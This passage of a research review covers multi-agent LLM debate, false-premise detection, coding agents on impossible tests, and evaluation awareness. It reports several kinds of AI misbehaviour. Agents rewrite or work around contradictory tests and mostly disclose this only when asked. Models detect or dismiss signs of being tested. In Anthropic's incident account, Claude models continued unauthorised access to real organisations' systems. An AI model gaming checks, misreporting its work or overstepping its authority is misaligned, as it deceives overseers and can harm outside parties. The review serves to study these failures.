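Discussion could help if the agent that noticed the problem convinced the others. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens with wrong answers to questions about medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects. When most agents started with a wrong answer, the group ended with the correct one about a third of the time. When most started with the correct answer, the group ended with a wrong one about 9% of the time. A correct minority changed the result in 5.8% of debates and failed to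 in 13.5%.

A wrong framing persisted through the discussion in 60% of 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer and in 8% of 500 successful ones. This was the largest relative difference among the errors compared. It doesn't prove that the framing caused the failures, because a group that never abandons a wrong interpretation will usually give a wrong answer. The agents had also introduced these framings themselves, whereas a false premise in the prompt reaches every agent before the discussion starts.

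Debate can also produce less accurate answers than a vote without discussion. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three agents, using GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, on three sets of questions. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. The vote after debate was less accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the differences were small, but the accuracy of one group made up of the two weaker models fell from 40% to 28% on a test of academic subjects.

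Debate did better on school mathematics, where it improved six of the ten groups. A wrong calculation is often easy to demonstrate, so an agent with the right answer may convince the others more easily. Debate might also help agents detect the PCBench contradictions, since an agent can point to the two conflicting figures, whereas an invented legal concept gives it nothing so definite to point to.

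A group can also improve through debate and still do worse than its best member. When the group had one agent of each model, debate raised its accuracy on the academic questions from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

### Conformity

Wynn and colleagues found that agents often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading the others' reasoning. This is conformity if the agents switched because the others disagreed, regardless of how good the others' arguments were. The debate prompt may have encouraged conformity, because it included instructions to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and to give an updated answer.

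*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answer when every other agent supports the same falsehood. Thirteen models first answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions individually. Each model then read a conversation in which the other agents argued for a plausible wrong option. In one version, these agents had no particular roles. In another, one introduced the false answer, one invented supporting details, one claimed that the group agreed, one endorsed it as an expert, and one expressed doubt before giving in.

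| Model | Wrong when asked alone | Wrong after agents without roles | Wrong after agents with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 28.7% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 68.9% | 74.8% |

The version with roles produced more errors in 12 of the 13 models. Roles that help a group present a sound case, such as an expert or a supplier of details, can evidently also make a falsehood more convincing. The apparent sceptic may have been particularly harmful, because its eventual agreement suggests that someone has already considered the objection, but the experiment didn't test the roles separately.

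These agents followed a script, so the error rates measure how vulnerable a model is to a group that agrees, not how often ordinary groups converge on a falsehood. A false premise in a shared prompt could produce similar agreement without a script. If four agents each write a label about the chemistry prize, a fifth might treat their agreement as confirmation, even though all four took the claim from the same request.

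Xu and colleagues also tested whether the false answers persisted when a model later received only a summary of the conversation, but those results are less reliable because two of the reported figures conflict. After the conversation with roles, GPT-5 reportedly answered 39.3% of the questions wrongly but changed only 1.7% of its originally correct answers. It had started with 17.6% wrong, so a change that small would put its error rate at no more than about 19%.

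They then tried several defences, including prompts telling the model to rely on what it already knew and to scrutinise its sources. On average, the defences reduced the effect by 74.4%. A complete test would also need groups of agents that are right, because a model that ignores every other agent would reject useful corrections as well as falsehoods.

### Disagreement on demand

If agents agree too readily, a designer can tell one of them to disagree. Qian (2026) tested the effect of such instructions in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 questions about political and social issues. In each turn, an agent was told to seek common ground, respond neutrally or test the other's position with hostile questions. It then wrote a reply, reported how far it agreed with the previous agent, and chose an answer to the original question.

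Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when given friendly instructions, depending on the models and group size, and in 10% to 19% when given hostile ones. A separate model that read only the arguments usually found the same level of agreement that the agents had reported, so the disagreement was visible in the arguments themselves.

Qian found that the agents rarely changed their positions. They chose the same option in their first and last answers in 92% to 97% of cases. An opposing argument did weaken one model's support for its earlier reasoning. In 46 of 55 cases, that model went from complete to partial agreement with its own statement but kept the same answer.

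A devil's advocate may therefore produce a convincing objection that has no effect on the final answer. Opinion questions can't show how serious this problem is, because they have no correct answer and keeping the same opinion isn't a mistake. Agents in the other studies did change their answers, sometimes for the worse. But Qian's results show that the amount of disagreement in a transcript is a poor measure of whether the agents have reconsidered.

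### Correlated errors

Three agents that are each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority 78% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 70% of the time if they always made the same errors. The benefit of adding agents therefore depends on how often they fail on the same questions.

*Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) argues that agents in many debates have little independence because they all use the same underlying model. Pitre and colleagues found some support for this. Groups of identical models had more trouble correcting their errors than mixed groups did, but had fewer communication failures.

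Assigning the roles to different models can make them more independent. Chen and colleagues calculated that an ideal judge, one that always chose the correct model when two disagreed, would remove 18% to 77% of the errors the better model makes alone. The reductions were larger for models from different companies. Actual debates fell far short of this because a real judge doesn't know in advance which model is right.

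A misleading prompt can also make different models fail together. When Zhu, Li and Liu labelled a false claim as an instruction, all four models they tested, which came from different makers, chose the same wrong option more often than when the claim had no label. Agents that seem independent on ordinary questions may therefore be less independent when they all read the same false premise.

### The same computation for one model

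A debate with three agents and two further rounds needs nine answers before the final vote, so comparing it with one answer is unfair. One alternative is to have a single model answer nine times and take the most common result, a method known as self-consistency. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) uses a more exact rule, which divides the number of tokens the group writes by the average number in one independent answer. If the group wrote as much as 12 independent answers, its result has to beat a vote among 12. This rule doesn't count the tokens that agents read, and agents in a debate reread a lot.

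Such a comparison can show whether the benefit comes from discussion or from having several answers. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports that a NeurIPS 2025 paper separated the two and found that voting alone produced most of the gains attributed to debate.

Tran and Kiela also tested their information-theoretic argument for a single context by giving one model and several multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens. They used four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The parallel-roles design had two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic that looked for pitfalls and alternative interpretations. In the sequential design, a planner divided the question into steps for a chain of agents. The table shows average accuracy.

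| Limit on thinking tokens | One model | Debate | Parallel roles | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 37.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 38.7% |

The multi-agent designs outperformed a single model only when the token limit was too low for useful reasoning. At higher limits, debate and parallel roles did about as well as the single model, which used fewer tokens than it was allowed. Including a skeptic gave no general advantage.

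One result favours debate, although the averages don't show it. On the harder set of questions, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone. But Tran and Kiela also tried telling the single model to identify ambiguities, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. This raised its score to 45.5%, so a longer analysis by one model achieved most of the gain.

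All of these questions had sound premises, which may have favoured the single model. When it succeeded and the sequential design failed, its reasoning had usually stayed closer to the wording of the question, which could be a disadvantage when the question has a false premise. The study is good evidence against a general benefit from dividing the work, but weaker evidence about whether separate roles help challenge a prompt.

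*PACE* also reports an exception to the general pattern, from Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), who tested Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. The model scored 64.3% with one answer, 68.7% with a vote among ten, 70.0% with debate and 71.4% with a method that combines several agents' answers in stages. The two multi-agent methods kept their leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points over the vote when the comparison used similar amounts of computation. Among the studies that *PACE* analysed in this way, multi-agent methods came out ahead only in this one.

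*Think More or Read More?* (2026) suggests a possible reason why the studies disagree. In Wunderlich's experiment, each agent had its own context, whereas agents in some other experiments shared one. In a shared context, the other agents' messages take up space that an agent could otherwise use for reasoning.

### One model playing several parts

A single model can also play all the roles itself. In Solo Performance Prompting, an early method, one model takes on several personas that work on a task together. The experiments in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included a version for writing code that used two to five personas.

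For the museum label, a model might write first as a historian, then as a copy editor and finally as a sceptical visitor. Each persona prompts the model to consider the request from another angle, which could help it recall the physics prize. But all the personas share the same weights and context, so by the time the model wrote as the visitor, the context would already contain the false claim twice, once in the request and once in the historian's text.

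The prompt that helped Gemini 2.5 Pro is similar, but it assigns steps instead of personas. It directly asks the model to consider other interpretations, so it could plausibly expose a misleading framing. But it didn't help every model. On the same questions and with the same limit, Qwen3-30B fell from 27.1% to 24.8%.

The reasoning models that Fan and colleagues studied often generated objections to their own reasoning without being prompted to simulate a critic, yet left flaws they had identified out of their final answers. Similarly, a group of agents can overrule a member that has identified a flaw. Adding a simulated critic is unlikely to solve this problem unless the prompt also requires the final answer to report the critic's objection.

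### The best case for separate roles

Defenders of multi-role designs can reasonably say that many experiments tested poor protocols. Motger and colleagues found that most researchers adopt the same few conventions, such as letting every agent read every message and settling the result by vote, without comparing them with alternatives. A debate involves about a dozen such choices, so a failure of the usual version doesn't show that every version will fail.

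The collaborative debate by Chen and colleagues is the strongest example in favour of separate roles. It beat self-consistency and voting on tasks that require finding errors, using the same number of tokens. Its agents have to support their claims with quotations, and the protocol checks that each quotation exactly matches the source. They also look for weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they are, and the judge receives their disagreements instead of a forced consensus. For the library puzzle, an agent would have to quote both figures for the German books, which would present the contradiction to the judge. An exact quotation wouldn't help with the museum's request, because the words "Nobel Prize in Chemistry" do appear in it.

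Huang and colleagues tested whether teams of agents can recover when one agent makes mistakes. They made one agent faulty or inserted errors into its messages, then measured how much performance fell in six systems. Performance fell by an average of 23.7 points where agents passed work down a line, 10.5 where all agents talked to each other as equals, and 5.5 where one agent oversaw the others. Huang and colleagues attribute the smallest drop to the overseer's ability to compare several versions of an answer.

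The ranking may partly reflect differences in the tasks. Errors damaged performance most in programming, and each group without an overseer included one system that only wrote code. Both systems with an overseer did mathematics, translation and text evaluation as well as programming.

They also added two safeguards: an instruction that let every agent challenge the messages it received, and an extra agent that inspected and corrected messages. Together, these recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems. This is good evidence that explicit permission to object can help. However, the errors came from an agent, and the other agents could check its work against a sound task description. If the task description itself is wrong, an answer that follows it will look correct to an inspector that relies on the same description.

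Debate has a clearer advantage when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Qian cites a study by Kenton and colleagues (2024) in which debate beat direct answering when the debaters could read a source article and the judge could not. Results were mixed on tasks without this difference in information. An agent that had read the signed contract would have the same advantage over a judge who had seen only the user's request.

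Pitre and colleagues compared explicit agent roles with document retrieval by changing one feature of a system at a time. The roles had no detectable effect on how often agents failed. Retrieval reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that combine several facts, and it also made wrong framings less common.

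## Can a model with tools find out that its task description is untrue?

A model with tools can retrieve evidence that its prompt lacks. In the contract example, reasoning alone can't settle whether the contract ends on 3 March or 31 March. If the model can open files, it writes a request for the signed contract, and the surrounding software runs the request and adds the contract's text to the context. The wrong date is then an ordinary contradiction between two passages. Web searches can similarly provide evidence about public facts, and test runs can provide evidence about software.

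### Deciding to look

The model still has to use the tool. Suppose it opens the contract for 30% of notices, finds the end date in 95% of those contracts, and reports the conflict 90% of the time when the dates differ. It would then catch 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 26%, of the wrong dates. Even with perfect reading and reporting, it would catch only 30%.

Since the model can't tell in advance which dates are wrong, it needs a general reason to check, such as the cost of a mistake. A check is worthwhile when:

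chance that the premise is wrong × loss that the check would prevent > cost of the check

If one date in 20 is wrong and a faulty notice costs €1,000, checking saves an average of €50 per notice, far more than it costs to read a file. The model will weigh these costs only if it treats the date as something that could be wrong, though it doesn't have to suspect this particular date.

### Checking every premise as a routine

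A designer can take this decision away from the model by having the system check every question. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, turns the question into a logical form, which names a relation and the things it connects. "Was *The Return of the King* nominated for the Academy Award for Best Director?" becomes Nominated(*The Return of the King*, Academy Award for Best Director).
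2. A retriever searches a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of things and the relation between them, for the facts that best match the logical form.
3. The language model decides whether the retrieved facts conflict with the logical form.
4. If they do, the system adds a note that the question contains a false premise. A model then answers the question.

The researchers compared three retrievers with asking GPT-4o-mini directly whether a question contained a false premise. One retriever picks the most similar fact, another extracts a connected group of facts, and the third uses a language model to score how helpful each candidate fact is. In each table cell, the first number is the share of false premises flagged and the second is the share of sound premises flagged.

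| Test | No retrieval | Most similar fact | Connected facts | Facts scored by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-FPQ (questions about the arts) | 44.4%, 26.7% | 60.0%, 13.3% | 94.4%, 1.0% | 8.9%, 6.7% |
| CREAK (claims that combine facts and common sense) | 72.5%, 10.3% | 88.4%, 7.4% | 92.8%, 16.2% | 92.8%, 8.8% |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 18.8%, 1.5% | 94.1%, 16.3% | not tested | 88.2%, 16.3% |

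The CREAK results are the most encouraging. Retrieving the most similar fact raised the detection rate and lowered the false-challenge rate, so the system didn't improve just by objecting more readily. If one claim in 20 were false, precision would rise from 27% to 39%. But on FEVER, both rates went up. The third retriever caught 93% of false claims in CREAK but only 9% of false premises in KG-FPQ, so a method that works with one set of facts may fail with another.

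The logical form helped mainly by making search and comparison more exact. On FEVER, the system wrongly flagged 38.8% of sound claims when it used the original wording and 16.3% when it used the logical form, while the detection rate barely changed.

The 94.4% on KG-FPQ is less reliable. The published percentages fit a test of 105 questions, 90 with false premises and only 15 without. Wrongly objecting to one of the 15 sound questions would give a rate of 6.7%, so the published rate of 1.0% can't be right and probably means zero.

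The same imbalance affects the final-answer results. The right answer to every flawed question was "No", so a model that always answered "No" would have scored 86% on the KG-FPQ questions, more than the 83.8% GPT-4o-mini scored without help. A general warning that the question might contain a false premise raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 92.4%, and so did the full system. For Qwen2.5-7B, the warning lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 86.7%, while the system raised it to 95.2%. This suggests that warning a model only about suspicious questions avoids some of the harm of warning it about all of them.

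None of these tests required the system to uncover a presupposition. A typical KG-FPQ question asks directly whether Hercules is a cast member of *The Return of the King*, and CREAK and FEVER consist of plain claims. The system also had a suitable source of facts for each test. When Wang and colleagues gave premise checkers more natural questions, even a checker with web search rejected many true presuppositions.

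### Code whose tests contradict its description

A coding agent is a model that can read and change a project's files and run tests. It often has the evidence it needs to find a mistake in its task description, so how it uses that evidence matters more than whether it can get it.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that no correct program can pass them. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers but include a test that passes only if the function rejects 7. In "one-off" tasks, a single expected result is wrong, while in "conflicting" tasks, two tests expect different results for the same input. The agent's instructions are to follow the written specification and, if the tests contradict it, to stop and explain the problem. An agent that passes the tests has therefore disregarded these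 instructions.

On tasks from large software projects, GPT-5 did this in 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 did it in 50% of the conflicting ones. GPT-5 did it in only 2.9% of one-off tasks that required a single short program.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models worked around the tests. On short conflicting tasks, GPT-5 did so 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests and 1% of the time under the strictest instructions. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. The stricter wording did not significantly affect performance on the original tasks, whose tests were sound. It worked better than the medical warnings in *Cancer-Myth*, probably because an agent can compare a test with its specification directly.

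Zhong and colleagues also reduced workarounds by letting agents end the task and flag it for a human. In the standard version, an agent that had not passed the tests received a failure message and another turn, so it had little to gain from objecting. On the conflicting tasks from large projects, the option to flag cut GPT-5's workaround rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in performance on sound tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

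A low workaround rate doesn't prove that agents noticed the contradiction, because an agent that tries to satisfy the tests and fails also lowers the rate. Changing the tests also broke some of the test files, so *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks from the large projects. Zhong and colleagues had kept a changed test if both the correct solution and an untouched program failed it, which also happens when the file is broken.

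Newer models still work around such contradictions. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of results that Anthropic published in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did this on 37.5% of a different set of impossible coding problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it on 45.0%. Telling the models not to do this lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

An agent that works around a contradiction in its task may have detected it. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models tasks from ImpossibleBench and found 55 workarounds. The models disclosed all 55 when asked for a final report, but had mentioned only two of them unasked. They often wrote no visible text while working, so many users would have seen only passing tests.

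### Missing tools and mistaken bug reports

A task description can also imply that a job is possible when the agent lacks the means to do it. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) created such tasks by removing tools that seemed essential. The best of nine models kept working on 23.5% of them, and continuing often used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early. Dividing the work between several agents reduced the rate to as little as 2.6%, but that figure alone doesn't show how often those agents would abandon a feasible task.

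Some of the tasks labelled infeasible were apparently feasible. GPT-5.5 correctly completed 223 of them, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 460. An agent that looks for another route may therefore be right to doubt the claim that none exists.

Real bug reports contain many kinds of mistaken premises. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) sorts invalid reports by cause. In some, the software works as designed and the user expected something else. In others, the fault lies in an outside system or the user's settings, or a newer version has already fixed it. An agent may not be able to tell this from the report alone, but it can look up the intended behaviour in the documentation or run the newer version.

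A report can also describe a real fault but give the wrong cause. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests this by giving coding agents a plausible but incorrect diagnosis of a bug. Some agents adopted it completely. One saw evidence against the diagnosis but still changed the function named in it, adding a redundant and incorrect fix. Another didn't repeat the diagnosis but spent its effort investigating the part of the program identified there. The best responses relied on the correct information instead.

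A false premise can shape an agent's search even when the agent doesn't accept it. The second agent chose where to look based on the wrong diagnosis, and a search that starts in the wrong place may turn up only irrelevant evidence. An agent could test the diagnosis by reproducing the bug and then checking whether changing the suspected function affects it.

### Recognising a staged test

Results on impossible tasks are harder to interpret if a model realises that the task is a test. OpenAI reports that when a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and that evaluation awareness limits what can be concluded from the results.

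Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Developers often test models by presenting an invented user or workplace as real. A model that recognises such a test has detected that the whole situation described in its prompt is false.

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked nine models to classify 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

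*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that worked well for one could leave another near chance. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best.

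These figures measure prompted detection, since the questions raise the possibility of a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what models would notice without being asked. The scores may also depend partly on writing style. Models from every family rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, though all the transcripts compared were real.

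Six models answered two questions about each of these real coding conversations, and around half of their answers wrongly indicated that the conversation was a test. A model can therefore have a good AUROC and still raise many false alarms.

Models raise the possibility much less often when nobody asks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures this by searching a model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested. *SayDo* (2026) used a similar method on models controlling simulated robots in hazardous tasks. Where the reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-response episodes and 6% of longer ones. Most of these suspicions came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images did not look like photographs.

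Unspoken recognition may be more common. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signals consistent with test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations that Claude users had agreed to share. If one conversation in 20 were a test, those rates would mean that at least 58% of the conversations with these signals were tests. The comparison is loose, because programming problems differ from ordinary conversations in many ways besides being tests.

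In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was working on BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it guessed that it was being evaluated and named BrowseComp as the likely test. This is good evidence that a model can question the situation its context presents.

Recognizing that a task description is untrue doesn't always change what a model does. In one SayDo episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then decided that it was probably meant to follow the operator's instruction, and did so.

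A model may also suspect a test mostly because of the kind of task it is given, rather than the evidence in front of it. The British institute points out that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model given such a task can reasonably suspect a test, but it would be wrong if the task were real.

### A simulation that was real

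Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models made this mistake and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The company found them by reviewing 141,006 runs.

In the exercise, the models had to find a piece of information hidden on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but it set no limits on where they could look. The claim about internet access was false. The machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

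The models had tools that could reveal this, and all of them saw signs that the prompt was wrong.

| Model | Signs that the systems were real | How the model interpreted them | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with a website under the fictional target's name | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but decided in two that it must be part of the exercise | Continued |
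| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Genuine security certificates and the current date | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model (one run) | A machine in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise | Assumed at first that everything was simulated, then concluded that the target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 came close to correctly challenging the premise of its task. Early in the run, it reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. But it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the certificates, and took this as a sign of a simulation. It also treated the 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. A model whose training data end earlier may well find the true date suspicious, much as some of Song's reviewers denied the existence of tools they had never heard of.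 When outside systems later responded to its actions, Mythos 5 assumed that they were scripted parts of the exercise and never reconsidered its conclusion.

Anthropic notes that these exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that the target is real. Suppose a model thinks there is a 1% chance that its network is real, then sees something five times as likely on a real network as in a good simulation. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises only to about 5%. A simulation is still more likely, but a 5% chance of harming a real organisation is a strong reason to stop and ask. Mythos 5 had already worked out that the harm would be serious if the network were real.

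Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the systems were real but didn't stop in any of them, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The coding agents that found a contradiction and worked around it behaved similarly, though with far less serious consequences.

Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised, from the lengths to which Mythos 5 had to go, that this was no longer just an exercise, though no human faced the same situation. Anthropic also notes that only the newest of the three models stopped, which would fit a trend towards better behaviour. But the models faced different scenarios and different signs that their task description was untrue, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. When it published its account, it was still arranging for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems,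 to review the transcripts.

The incidents also reveal a gap in tests of evaluation awareness. These tests give a model credit for suspecting that an apparently real situation is staged, but a model that readily suspects staging could be more likely to dismiss signs that a supposed simulation is real. A fuller test would include both staged situations described as real and real situations described as simulations, and would measure the errors on each separately.

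Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, partly because the prompt contained false information. It believes Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly listed the systems that were part of the exercise. Such a limit could have worked even with the false claim still in the prompt, because the models would not have needed to decide whether other systems were real.
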